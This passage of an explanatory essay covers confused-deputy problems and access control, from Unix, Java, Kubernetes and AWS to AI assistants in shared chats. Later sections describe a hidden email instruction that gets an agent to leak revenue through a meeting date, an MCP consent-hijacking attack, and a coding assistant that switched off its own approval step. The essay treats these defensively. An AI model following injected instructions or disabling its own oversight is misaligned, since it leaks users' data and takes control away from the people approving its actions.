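Under these assumptions, the system will refuse the compiler's write to STAT unless the user's request starts with the permission (STAT, write), because the request causes that write. But if the request has that permission, the user can name STAT as the debug file and overwrite the statistics. The designers could avoid this by defining a narrower operation, such as "add a usage record", and giving the request permission for that instead of (STAT, write).

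*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter definition, in which an agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource that it has permission to access but the user who started the task doesn't. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and runs the query.

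The compiler's write to STAT also meets this definition. The accompanying explanation refers to access that the user requested, and users of the compiler don't request access to STAT, but the formal condition doesn't require such a request. Taken literally, the condition would also make Maya's filing assistant a confused deputy whenever it wrote to its own activity log, so a monitoring tool built on it would raise an alarm at every log entry.

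An older definition looks at how much control an attacker has over the result. In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. For each file that an attacker might want to change, at least one of two conditions must hold:

- The file ends up with the same contents whatever the attacker does.
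- The attacker could have written those contents to the file directly.

Neither condition holds for BILL. The write to STAT also fails the test, because Hardy's compiler recorded which language features people used, and that depends on the program the user submits. If the compiler had instead added the same fixed entry on every run, the first condition would hold, since the user would have no control over the contents, and there would be no fault.

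Rajani and colleagues deal with this by letting a programmer *endorse* part of a program, which excludes that part from the test. Their example is a compiler that charges for its use and calculates each bill from the source file. The customer can change the bill by submitting a longer file, as intended, so the programmer endorses the code that writes the bill. The programmer doesn't endorse the code that writes the compiled program to a file the customer chooses, so that code still fails the test if the customer names the billing file.

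Their test also catches attacks in which the attacker doesn't choose the file. Suppose a program copies text from a file that anyone can edit into a protected database. An attacker can put false information in the database without naming it. This fails the test, but Gallo's narrower definition excludes it because the request has to designate the target.

Both definitions that exclude the ordinary write to STAT depend on a judgement about what the deputy is supposed to do, which can't be determined from the permissions alone. Under Gallo's definition, somebody decides what counts as housekeeping. Under the older one, a programmer decides what to endorse.

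### Cross-site request forgery

Web browsers can be confused deputies too. When Maya logs in to her bank's website, the site gives her browser a *cookie*, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The bank takes the cookie as evidence that the request is hers. If she visits an attacker's page while still logged in, the page can make her browser send the bank a request to transfer money to the attacker. The browser attaches the cookie as usual, and the bank makes the transfer. This attack is called *cross-site request forgery*, and Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, explain that it works because websites authenticate the browser and not the user. They found that an attacker's page could open a new account in the name of a customer of ING Direct, then the fourth-largest savings bank in the United States, add the attacker as a payee and transfer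 money out. The bank appears to have fixed the flaw before they published.

Unlike Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority for the user's purpose, the browser uses Maya's authority for the attacker's. Limiting the browser to what Maya can do wouldn't help, because she is allowed to transfer her own money. The bank needs to know where the request came from. In one long-standing defence, the bank puts a large random number in each of its own forms and rejects any request without it, since the attacker's page can't read the number. Browsers can also send a label called Sec-Fetch-Site, which shows whether a request came from one of the bank's own pages, so the bank can refuse transfers that started elsewhere. All major browsers have supported this label since 2023, and *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a guide to defences as of 2025, recommends relying mainly on it. In *ACLs don't*, Close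 blames such attacks on access control lists in general, arguing that they can't give correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them.

### One customer's role used for another

Cloud services face a similar problem when one company works for many customers. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a business, Example Corp, that helps customers reduce their AWS bills. A customer creates a role in her AWS account that can read her usage data, allows Example Corp to take on the role, and tells Example Corp the role's name. Role names aren't secret, so another customer can learn or guess the name and give it to Example Corp as their own. When the second customer asks for a report, Example Corp takes on the first customer's role and reads her data. AWS allows this because the request comes from Example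 Corp, which she has authorized to use the role.

AWS's remedy is an *external ID*, a label that Example Corp assigns to each customer. Say the first customer's ID is 12345 and the other's is 67890. The first customer adds a condition to her role so that Example Corp can take it on only if the request includes 12345. In each request, Example Corp includes the ID of the customer it is working for. If the other customer submits the name of the first customer's role, Example Corp sends 67890 with it, and AWS refuses the request.

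The external ID doesn't have to be secret, because Example Corp decides which ID to send. The other customer gains nothing by discovering 12345. For the same reason, AWS requires Example Corp to generate the IDs. If customers could choose their own, the attacker would choose 12345.

Like hat switching, an external ID makes the deputy state whose authority it is using, but it works for any number of customers. It has a similar weakness, because Example Corp has to send the correct ID every time. The customer also has to put the condition in her role, because a role without it will accept a request with any ID or none. AWS therefore advises companies like Example Corp to test each new role with and without the correct ID, and not to store the role's name if the role works without the correct ID.

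Some of AWS's own services can avoid external IDs by checking the customer's rights directly. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) gives the examples of EC2, which rents out virtual computers, and Lambda, which runs customers' code on request. Both services use a role for a customer only if the role belongs to the customer's account and the customer has permission to pass it to a service, so a customer can't get either service to use somebody else's role just by knowing its name. Example Corp can't use this method because its work depends on using roles in other accounts.

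## When may an agent do more than the person it serves?

Some programs are useful only because they have rights that their callers lack, as Hardy's compiler did when it wrote to STAT. Suppose Maya's firm has ten employees and wants her to know the average salary, but not what anyone earns. The payroll program has to read all ten salaries to work out the average, but the basic intersection rule would forbid it to read them while it acts for her.

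The firm can treat the average salary as a separate resource. It gives Maya the permission (average salary, read) and leaves (salaries, read) with the payroll program. Maya may then request the average, and the program uses its own permission to read the salaries and calculate it. But the system now checks only whether Maya may ask for the average, so what she can learn from the salary file depends on the payroll program's code.

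Code that is meant to reveal average salaries but not individual ones is easy to get wrong. Suppose the program lets Maya choose which employees to include. She asks for all ten and gets an average of £40,000, so the total is £400,000. She then leaves out the manager and gets an average of £35,000 for the other nine, or £315,000. The manager earns the difference, £85,000. A rule against averaging fewer than five salaries wouldn't help, because both groups are larger than that. Offering only the average for the whole firm would help until somebody leaves and she compares the figures from before and after.

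### Set-user-ID programs

Since the early 1970s, Unix has let a program have more rights than the user who starts it. A running Unix program has a *real* user ID, which records who started it, and an *effective* user ID, which determines what files it may open. The two are normally the same, but if the program's file has the *set-user-ID* mark, the effective ID is that of the file's owner.

The usual example is passwd, the command for changing a password. Only root, the administrator account with rights to everything, can write to the file that holds the password data. The passwd program belongs to root and has the mark, so Maya can run it to change her own password. While it runs, it can write to any file on the computer, so Unix no longer prevents her from changing a colleague's password. The programmer has to prevent that by making the program compare her real user ID with the account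 she names.

The programmer also has to allow for everything else the caller controls, such as the program's arguments and environment settings. In 2022 the security company Qualys reported a fault that had existed since 2009 in pkexec, a set-user-ID program that most Linux distributions installed by default. The code did not handle an empty argument list, so anyone with an ordinary account could start pkexec with one and become root.

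A set-user-ID program that writes to a file of the user's choosing must apply the user's rights to that file. Unix has a call that checks access with the real user ID, but the user may be able to substitute another file between the check and the write. The program is safer if it switches its effective ID back to the user's before opening the file, because Unix then checks access and opens the file in one step. This is much like Tymshare's hat switching, and it fails in the same way if the programmer forgets to switch.

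### Java's stack inspection

Java's designers wanted to run code from different sources inside one program, such as a web page's applet alongside Java's own libraries. An optional component, the Security Manager, gave each piece of code permissions based on its source. When code attempted a sensitive operation, Java checked the *stack*, the record of procedure calls still in progress, and refused the operation if any caller lacked the permission.

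Suppose a downloaded chart plug-in calls the firm's payroll library, which calls Java's file library to open the salary file. Both libraries may read that file, but the plug-in may not. Java starts with the most recent caller:

1. The file library has the permission, so Java continues.
2. The payroll library has it too, so Java continues.
3. The plug-in doesn't have it, so Java refuses the request.

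By default, then, the effective permissions are the intersection of all the callers' permissions, and the plug-in can't show an average. To make an exception, the payroll library's programmer puts the code that reads the file inside a call named doPrivileged. The check now goes differently:

1. The file library has the permission, so Java continues.
2. The payroll library has it and made the doPrivileged call, so Java stops there and allows the request.

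When a plug-in calls trusted code that uses doPrivileged, Java does not check the plug-in's permissions for the privileged operation. The plug-in would gain nothing by calling doPrivileged itself, because Java would then check the plug-in's own permissions.

The extra rights apply only inside the marked block, so a reviewer can find every exception by searching for doPrivileged. The programmer has to make sure that callers can't misuse the code in the block. Java's own developers failed to do this in their graphics library, where a helper took the name of a private field from its caller and unlocked that field inside a doPrivileged block. In August 2012, attackers' applets used the helper to reach a field that recorded permissions, gave themselves full permissions and turned off the Security Manager.

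Stack inspection also misses code that has already finished. In the UC Davis example, the helper has left the stack by the time the main program tries to delete the system file, so Java would allow the deletion.

Java's developers marked the Security Manager for removal in Java 17 (2021) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (March 2025). Few programs used it, and it took a lot of work to maintain. Old code that calls doPrivileged still runs, but the call no longer affects permissions. A firm that wants to keep the plug-in from accessing the salary file now has to run the plug-in as a separate process and have the operating system restrict it.

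### Procedures with their author's rights

Databases can store procedures as well as data. A procedure can run with the rights of its caller or its owner, who is normally its author. Oracle and MySQL use the author's rights unless the author chooses otherwise, while PostgreSQL uses the caller's unless the author writes "SECURITY DEFINER".

This works well for the average salary. An administrator who can read the salary table writes a procedure that returns only the average, and lets Maya run it. The database checks that Maya may run the procedure and that the administrator may read the table, but not whether Maya may read the table.

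The author has to control who can run the procedure, because PostgreSQL by default lets every user of the database run a new one. The author also has to fix what the names in the code refer to. If the code calls a function by its short name, PostgreSQL searches a list of places for it, and the caller can change that list. Maya could put her own function with the same name in one of those places, and it would run with the administrator's rights. The author can prevent this by setting the list in the procedure's definition. If the procedure builds a database query from text that Maya supplies, she may also be able to add her own query.

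### Permissions with no signed-in user

A nightly backup has no caller whose rights could limit it. Microsoft offers application permissions for such programs, and an administrator must grant each one directly to the program. The program signs in under its own identity, and its access token lists these permissions in a field labelled "roles" instead of "scp". Some operations don't accept application permissions. For example, a program can view reports in Power BI, Microsoft's data analysis service, only on behalf of a signed-in user.

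With no P to intersect, the basic rule reduces to E = G. That is appropriate for a backup, but people can also query a program that holds application permissions. If Ana asks such a program for a file, Microsoft's file service receives a request that doesn't mention her and will return any file in the organisation. The programmer therefore has to make the program check what Ana may read and withhold the rest. Under a delegated permission, the service would do this itself.

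### Assistants built by one person and used by many

Someone who builds an AI assistant for colleagues can accidentally create a similar exception. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants with little programming, the builder is called the *maker*. The maker can connect the assistant's tools to other services with either the user's credentials or the maker's own. Microsoft warns that if the tools use the maker's credentials, a user might retrieve information or take actions that only the maker's account permits.

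Microsoft (2026) lists running an assistant on its maker's credentials among ten common mistakes in setting up assistants. Makers often use their own credentials for convenience during testing, and the assistant keeps those rights after they publish it. The screen for adding tools defaults to the user's credentials and warns makers who change this setting.

An assistant with its maker's credentials resembles a set-user-ID program, but it usually lacks such a program's checks. The programmer of passwd knew that it would run with root's rights and wrote code to compare user IDs. The assistant's maker may have written only an instruction such as "don't discuss salaries", which a language model can misread or fail to follow.

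Administrators can block makers' credentials entirely. Each user then has to sign in to the services the assistant uses, and the assistant can do only what that user's account allows. But scheduled and background agents stop working, because nobody is there to sign in.

### A conversation with three people

Suppose Alice builds an assistant and adds it to a group chat with Bob and Charlie. Bob asks it to summarise everything on file about a project, and all three can see the answer. The assistant's grant covers all four of the project's files, but the people differ in what they may read:

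- Alice: plan, budget, salaries
- Bob: plan, budget, contract
- Charlie: plan

The result depends on whose rights the assistant uses.

| Rights used | Files it can read | What leaks | What it withholds from Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's, as the maker | plan, budget, salaries | salaries to Bob and Charlie, budget to Charlie | contract |
| Bob's, as the person asking | plan, budget, contract | contract to Alice and Charlie, budget to Charlie | nothing |
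| Those all three share | plan | nothing | budget, contract |

Using Alice's rights is the worst choice here because it exposes the salaries and still leaves out a file that Bob is entitled to see. Using Bob's rights would be correct in a private conversation, and the leak occurs only because other people can read the answer.

Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, uses the asking person's rights in Teams group chats, where the feature is in preview. If everyone in the chat has access to the sources, Copilot posts its answer at once. Otherwise, according to Microsoft, it first shows the answer to the asker, who can approve or reject it. Bob would get a summary of three files and decide whether Alice and Charlie should see it. Copilot reads files using Bob's rights, and the intersection of everyone's rights determines only whether he has to review the answer. Microsoft's *Share an agent from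 SharePoint in Teams* describes a similar review for assistants built on its document-sharing service, which refuse to answer if the chat includes guests.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues for checking which files all participants may read before the model receives any. If Alice asks for a reply to an email from Bob, with Charlie copied in, the assistant should use only content that all three may read. If Alice reviews each draft, she can consent to the use of content beyond that.

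The paper's example shows why Alice's consent has to cover the sources of a reply as well as its wording. Bob sends her an email with a hidden instruction for her agent to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest a meeting on that day of the month. The revenue is $7 million, so the agent drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the reply, revealing the revenue to Bob.

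The assistant may reveal only what everyone has the right to see, but it makes less sense to limit its changes to those everyone has the right to make. If Bob may edit the budget and asks the assistant to correct a figure, Charlie's lack of access is no reason to refuse. The assistant only has to keep the figure out of its reply.

The intersection also changes when people join or leave the chat. If Charlie leaves, the assistant can use the budget, because Alice and Bob are both allowed to read it. But if Charlie joins after the assistant has summarised the budget, he may be able to scroll up and read the summary. Checking permissions when the assistant answers doesn't prevent this, so the chat would have to hide its history from him.

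When the assistant from Glean, a workplace search company, answers publicly in a channel, it uses only content that is publicly accessible or that anyone in the organisation can search for, so it doesn't compare the members' rights. A user can ask for a private answer that draws on restricted files. The rule for public answers is safe among colleagues, but it can be much stricter than the intersection of the members' rights. If the firm had shared the project plan with only Alice, Bob and Charlie, the public answer would leave it out.

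Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to training. A company that trains a model on internal documents should give it only to people who are allowed to read all of them, because the model may reveal what it learned. Alice and Bob could share a model trained on the plan and the budget, but a model for all three could use only the plan. Finding the largest combination of documents and users is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning service uses a simpler method based on the groups already named in the documents' access control lists.

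### Giving the agent an identity of its own

Claude Tag is an AI assistant from Anthropic that works in the channels of Slack, a workplace chat service. In a channel, it uses services through its own accounts, which an administrator sets up, instead of acting as the user. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons. Agents now schedule work for themselves and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager direct one assistant together, no one person's permissions are always the right ones.

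Under this model an administrator decides what the assistant can do in each channel, and everyone there gets the same access. A member who can't open a code repository can ask the assistant to read it if the channel's settings allow that. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but considers it a necessary step for autonomous agents that serve whole teams. One practical advantage is that other services record the assistant's actions under its own name. An administrator can also end its access everywhere by revoking one identity, without going through dozens of users' accounts.

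In the example, suppose the assistant's account can read the plan and the budget. Charlie can then get the budget by asking the assistant for it, while Bob can't get the contract. Anthropic suggests that administrators can match a channel's access to that of its least privileged member. That would leave only the plan, the intersection of the three people's rights. But an administrator has to work out this intersection by hand and revise it whenever the membership or anyone's rights change.

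Channel membership therefore becomes a form of access control. Anthropic warns that if an administrator attaches access to a public channel, anyone who joins gets it. By default, the assistant doesn't answer in channels that include guests. An administrator can choose a setting that lets it answer there without the access it inherits from the wider workspace. But Anthropic notes that access attached directly to the channel still applies, and guests can use it through the assistant.

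An agent's "own" account can also be someone's personal account. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), from the security company Tenable, reports that for services such as Google Drive, the connection reuses the login of the administrator who set it up. If that is the administrator's everyday login, the channel gets the administrator's rights, much as users of a Copilot Studio agent can get its maker's rights. Anthropic advises administrators to create a dedicated account for the assistant in each service.

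Anthropic's June article also said that a shared channel could never give access to someone's private documents, because the assistant used no personal credentials there. Its documentation now describes an exception. If Bob's request needs his own calendar or email, the assistant can ask to use his connection, and it works with his permissions for that request alone. Bob can review every result before it appears in the channel, or only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive. According to Anthropic, the check doesn't test whether the other people in the channel have the same access as he does.

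### Letting the agent act only for a user

Ibrahim and Li agree that an agent should have its own identity, but they want it to act only with authority delegated by a user. The system would check each action against both the agent's identity and that authority. A company could then reuse its existing access rules for employees instead of writing a second set for their agents.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes a related argument about accountability. Legitimate authority comes from people, so each action should be traceable to something a person delegated, and that person should be able to contest it afterwards. By this standard, an assistant shouldn't read a repository for a member who has no access to it, even if an administrator has opened the repository to the channel.

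Curity, which sells identity software, objects in *AI Agent Access Control* that a channel's settings stay in force until somebody changes them. It recommends deciding on every request whether this agent may take this action for this user at this moment. Tenable prefers that the agent use the user's own rights where the task allows it, but accepts a shared identity for long-running jobs and team-owned automation.

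The two sides disagree more about rights than about identity. With a delegated token, a service can record what the assistant did and still limit the assistant to what Maya may do.

An agent that works unattended doesn't always need rights of its own. OAuth lets a program renew a user's delegation without a new sign-in, so an assistant could summarise Ana's mail overnight and still be limited by her current rights. If Ana left the firm, the summaries would stop, as they should. The monthly payroll, however, is the firm's job and should continue after the person who set it up leaves, so it is better to give it its own account.

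Anthropic has said it plans an optional check under which Claude Tag acts only if both the channel's settings and the asking user's permissions allow it. This applies the basic rule, with the channel's settings as the grant. Even if the assistant's account could read both the plan and the budget, the assistant would refuse to show Charlie the budget. But if Bob asked for the budget in the same channel, Charlie could read the answer unless the check also covered everyone who could see that answer.

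## How can a permission setting give an agent new authority?

Ben works for a firm where every employee has an agent, and a settings service records what each agent may do. Ben can read file A and nothing else, so P = {(A, read)}. On his agent's settings page, he selects file B and ticks "write". The settings service runs with an administrator's rights, including the right to edit every agent's grant, so that it can save changes for any employee.

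Suppose the system checks only whether the settings service may edit the grant. It may, so the service adds (B, write). The agent has its own account and the file server checks only the grant, so E = G. The agent can now write to B, and Ben can tell it what to write. He has gained access that the firm never gave him, using a page designed to limit his agent.

This makes the settings service a confused deputy. It holds an administrator's authority to maintain the firm's settings, and Ben led it to use that authority for his own purpose. Hardy's case also began with a setting, since the compiler was safe until Tymshare gave it the home files licence. But the compiler overwrote the billing file only once, whereas Ben's new permission stays in the grant until somebody removes it, so every write to B until then passes the file server's check.

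The service could also check that Ben owns the agent. That would stop him from changing a colleague's agent, but he could still add (B, write) to his own. The right to edit an agent's settings is different from the right to write to B.

### Three repairs

The firm could repair the system in three ways:

- **Intersect:** the file server compares the grant with Ben's current rights whenever the agent acts, as in the basic rule.
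- **Refuse:** the service rejects any setting that exceeds the rights of the person making it, and the file server still checks only the grant.
- **Remove only:** the agent starts with a copy of Ben's rights, and the service offers only operations that take permissions away.

| Event | Intersect | Refuse | Remove only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for (B, write) | saved, but has no effect | refused | not available |
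| Ben later gains (B, write) | the saved setting takes effect | agent can't write to B until Ben asks again | agent can't write to B |
| Ben later loses (A, read) | agent loses it too | agent keeps it | agent keeps it |
| An administrator who can write to B adds that right to Ben's agent | saved, but has no effect | accepted, so the agent can write to B | not available |

Intersecting handles every later loss of rights, but it leaves unused permissions in the grant. These take effect if Ben's rights grow, as happened with Ana's assistant. Intersecting also can't limit a program that has no P, such as the nightly backup.

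Refusing keeps such permissions out of the grant. Its main weakness is that it checks rights only once. It also checks the rights of whoever makes the setting, which may differ from those of the person the agent serves. In the last row of the table, the administrator passes the check, but the permission benefits Ben.

The reverse can happen under intersection. Suppose Ben sets up an agent for Dana, who is allowed to read the salaries, and has it send him a weekly report. He adds (salaries, read) to the agent's grant. Dana also holds that permission, so it is in the intersection, and the agent reads the salaries and reports them to Ben. Refusing his change would have prevented this, because Ben can't read the salaries himself.

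The two checks therefore work better together. Let M(0) be the rights of whoever makes the setting, at the moment they make it. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". The combined rule is

E(t) = G ∩ P(t), where G ⊆ M(0)

When Ben configures his own agent, M and P are the same, so this works like checking Ana's rights both at the grant and at each use. The combined rule is inconvenient when one person configures agents for others. A help-desk employee who sets up the payroll manager's assistant would need permission to read the salaries, which is worse than what the rule was meant to prevent.

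Offering only removals is the simplest repair to check, since no request can add anything. But if Ben removes (A, read) by accident, restoring it is an addition, so an "undo" button needs the same check as any other grant. The service also has to define removal by its effect, because in a system with explicit denials, deleting a "deny" line widens access. And the starting copy of Ben's rights goes out of date, as the table shows, unless the system also intersects it with his current rights.

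### Role creation in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across a group of computers called a *cluster*, rejects settings that would grant more rights than their author has. A *role* in Kubernetes is a list of permissions, and a *binding* gives a role to people or programs. Either can cover the whole cluster or one *namespace*, a section of the cluster that might belong to a single team.

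Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that someone can create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it, over at least as much of the cluster. For example, a user who can't list the passwords and keys stored across the cluster can't write a role that allows it. A similar check applies to bindings. Without it, Ben could get around the rule by binding his agent to a role that an administrator had written. Kubernetes makes these checks in the interface through which people edit roles, so they apply even if the cluster uses another method to authorize ordinary requests.

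There are two exceptions, which an administrator must grant explicitly. A user with the "escalate" permission can put any permission into a role. A user with the "bind" permission for a particular role can give that role to others without holding its permissions, which solves the help-desk problem. In the documentation's example, a user may assign three standard roles (admin, edit and view) within one namespace. The exception doesn't stop that user from taking the admin role, so an administrator should treat permission to bind a role as equal in power to the role itself.

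Someone also has to be exempt from the rule at first, because nobody in a new cluster has permissions to pass on. Kubernetes has a built-in group for this, whose members can do anything. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises against adding users to it, because members bypass all the checks and deleting their bindings doesn't remove their access.

The system checks a role author's permissions when the author creates or updates the role. If the author later changes jobs and loses some of those permissions, the role keeps them, and so does every agent bound to it.

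A role can also gain permissions after people have received it. An administrator can define a combined role that collects the rules of every role with a certain label. If someone then writes a new role with that label, Kubernetes adds its rules to the combined role, and everyone who holds that role gets them. Whoever writes the new role must already hold those permissions, but doesn't have to create a binding or look at the list of people who will receive them. Nobody can change which role an existing binding refers to, however. They have to delete the binding and create another, which is meant to ensure that somebody checks the full list of recipients.

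A larger gap is that the rule compares permissions, not authority. Programs in Kubernetes run under *service accounts*, which have their own permissions. Someone who may start programs in a namespace can run one under any service account there, and so can do anything those accounts can do. The standard edit role doesn't let its holder view or change roles but does let them start programs. If Ben has the edit role, he can't create a role that grants access to the payroll data, but he can read the data by starting a program under a service account that has access.

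The Kubernetes documentation describes other indirect ways to gain authority. In some clusters, the labels on a namespace determine which safety rules apply to the programs inside it, so anyone who can edit the labels may also be able to loosen those rules. If someone creates an account with the same name as a deleted user, the new account gets any rights still recorded under that name. A reviewer who checks only roles and bindings could miss both, because neither action looks like granting a permission.

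### Permissions boundaries in AWS

AWS's permissions boundaries let someone grant rights that they don't hold, up to a maximum that an administrator sets. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an administrator named María wants Zhang to create accounts for new employees. The new employees must not be able to manage accounts, open the storage bucket that holds the company's logs, or remove their own limits.

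María writes one boundary for the new employees and another for Zhang. Zhang's boundary lets him create an account only if he attaches the employees' boundary to it. He may then give the account any permissions, because they take effect only where the attached boundary also allows them. When Zhang forgets to attach the boundary, AWS refuses to create the account. On his second attempt he attaches it and creates an account for Nikhil, with a policy that nominally gives full control over the company's accounts. The only account settings the boundary lets Nikhil manage are his own password and keys.

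Zhang can't use the company's storage service, but he can create a user who can. AWS says that María is in effect trusting Zhang with access to the storage. Under the Kubernetes rule, Zhang couldn't have given Nikhil that access without an exception. The boundary limits what Zhang can do through other accounts, but it allows more than his own permissions do.

María's policy also lets Zhang reset passwords and create access keys for every user except her, so that he can help with sign-in problems. If the company had a second administrator, Zhang could create a key for that person's account and use it. To prevent this, María would have to exclude that account and remember to exclude the account of each administrator who joins later.

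María also forbids Zhang to edit the two boundary policies or to delete anyone's boundary, including his own. Without this rule, he could have removed his own limit and then done everything else.

As with session policies, a resource's own policy can grant a permission that the boundary omits, but not one that the boundary explicitly denies. Nikhil could therefore read a stored password if its policy named him, but he couldn't open the log bucket even if its policy did.

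A permissions boundary can also keep limiting a role after its creator's access ends. For example, AWS customers can give an outside company temporary access to set something up, and a role the company creates during that time could remain for years. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, a session policy limits what the company can do while it has access, and a permissions boundary limits every role it creates or manages.

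### Passing a role to a service

People also give roles to AWS's services so that a service can act for them later. For example, someone who sets up a virtual computer can attach a role to it, and the programs on that computer then have the role's permissions. AWS calls this *passing* a role.

This gives Ben another way to write to B. He could set up a scheduled job to do it and pass the job a role that can write to B. AWS warns of this, using the example of a user called Alice, who isn't allowed to use the storage service but can pass a role that is. AWS checks whether Alice has permission to pass that role, but doesn't compare the role's permissions with hers. For most services she passes the role once, during set-up, and the service uses it from then on.

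The administrator therefore has to compare each role's permissions with the user's. AWS advises that the roles a user can pass shouldn't grant more than the user already has, unless the user is already an administrator. Administrators often list the permitted roles by name or by a pattern, such as every role whose name begins with "EC2-roles-for-XYZ-". A pattern also covers roles created later, so if a colleague creates a powerful role with a matching name, Alice can pass it.

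If Alice may create a role with one particular name and attach any policy to it, she can give that role full access and pass it to a service, so restricting the name doesn't restrict what the role can do. AWS notes that anyone who can create a role and attach any policy to it can escalate their own permissions, and recommends that only administrators be allowed to create arbitrary service roles.

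An investigator may have trouble finding out that this happened, because AWS makes no separate log entry when someone passes a role. The investigator has to find the entry that records the creation of the job or virtual computer and check which role it received.

### Consent for the wrong program

A consent screen is also an interface for setting permissions. When Ben approves a program's request to use his files, he adds to that program's permissions. If the system later applies his approval to a different program, that program gains authority Ben never meant to give it.

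This can happen with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. An agent's software, the *client*, connects to an *MCP server*, which offers the tools. Some servers are proxies: they pass requests on to another company's service, such as online storage. A proxy may use one fixed OAuth identity with the storage service, whichever client it is working for. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this:

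1. Ben connects his assistant to his storage through the proxy. The storage service asks whether he approves the proxy, and he says yes. The service stores a cookie in his browser to record his consent.
2. An attacker registers a program of their own with the same proxy and sends Ben a link that starts a sign-in for that program.
3. Ben clicks the link. The proxy forwards the request under its usual identity. The storage service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
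4. The proxy sends a sign-in code to an address the attacker chose. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can then use the storage service as Ben.

The attack works only if the proxy has a fixed identity, clients can register themselves, the consent cookie has been set, and the proxy doesn't ask for consent separately for each client. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates the self-registration method the attack uses, but proxies that still support that method remain exposed.

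The basic rule doesn't stop this attack. Ben can open every file the attacker opens, so each request is within P. G is wrong because the storage service recorded Ben's consent as applying to the proxy, when he had meant it for his assistant. Intersecting a grant with the principal's rights is useful only if the principal made that grant to that agent.

To fix this, the proxy should keep its own list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the storage service. If the client isn't on Ben's list, the proxy must show a page that names the client, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. If the proxy uses cookies to remember approvals, each cookie must apply to one client, because a cookie that records only that Ben has consented would recreate the flaw.

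Model Context Protocol also describes a way for grants to grow gradually. An agent should begin with a few low-risk scopes and ask for more when a server refuses an operation. Each new request should include the client's old scopes, so that it doesn't lose access it already had. This is better than asking for everything at the start, but the requests never make the grant smaller. An assistant that once needed to delete a file may still have the right to delete months later, unless the token expires without being renewed or somebody withdraws the scope.

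### Agents that edit their own settings

Developers often call the program that carries out a model's requests a *harness*. It may include checkpoints where a person has to approve an action, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. Settings control which actions need approval, and a program that runs on somebody's own computer often keeps its settings in an ordinary file.

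A coding agent needs to write files to do its job. If it can write to the folder that contains its settings file, permission to edit that file can amount to permission to do anything the harness can do. In 2025, a flaw in a coding assistant let the assistant switch off its own approval step.

If an agent turns off an approval requirement, intersecting its grant with its principal's rights limits the damage but doesn't restore the requirement. Suppose Ben's agent may delete his files only after he confirms each deletion. If the agent turns off the confirmation, it still can't delete file B, because Ben can't, but it can delete any file Ben can delete, without asking him.

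An agent must not be able to write to anything that determines its own limits. María applied this rule to Zhang when she forbade him to edit or delete boundaries. For an AI agent, the rule covers the settings file, the list of actions that need approval, the record of past approvals and the program that enforces its limits. The agent can still propose a change, but the change should take effect only after a person confirms it somewhere the agent can't write or click.

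The harness can't always enforce this alone. It might block the model's file-editing tool from changing the settings file, but if the agent can also run commands on Ben's computer, a command can edit the same file. The operating system then has to protect the file from every program the agent starts. For example, the agent could run under a separate account that can read the settings but not change them.

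It is also hard to tell which settings affect permissions. An MCP client's configuration can list servers to start on the user's computer. Each entry includes a command to run, so adding one means running a program with the client's privileges. If a client can add such a server with one click, the Model Context Protocol requires it to show a warning with the full command and wait for the user's explicit approval. It also recommends running the server in a restricted environment with few privileges. An agent that could add an entry without the user's approval could give itself a new tool that is not named in any of its existing limits.

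A complete ban on self-editing would be stricter than necessary, because an agent can safely give up rights. Ben's agent could drop its permission to send mail before opening a document from a stranger. The remove-only repair works well here, provided that the agent can't restore the permission itself after reading.

### Can anyone check the settings in advance?

Before approving a set of rules, an administrator would like to know whether those rules could ever give Ben's agent write access to B. This is an instance of what researchers call the *safety question*, which is whether a given right can ever reach a subject that shouldn't have it.

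Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made the question precise using an access matrix and a fixed list of commands for changing it. Each command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, makes one or more basic changes: entering or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or resource. A command *leaks* a right if it enters the right in a cell that didn't have it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands from that matrix leaks the right.

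The faulty settings service has this command:

*If the user owns the agent, enter "write" in the agent's cell for the file.*

Ben owns his agent, so a single command leaks write access to B. The repaired command has a second test:

*If the user owns the agent and has "write" in their own cell for the file, enter "write" in the agent's cell for the file.*

Suppose that no other command can enter "write" or change who owns what, that Ben is his agent's only owner, and that nobody owns Ben. The agent can get write access to B only if Ben already has it. No command can give Ben that access, so the agent will never get it, however many times people use the service.

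That proof is short because there is only one command. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system and every starting matrix. They showed that an access matrix can imitate a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and the rights it holds over itself stand for the symbol in that square. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the squares in order. The commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always tell whether this right will leak could also tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, and mathematicians had already proved that impossible.

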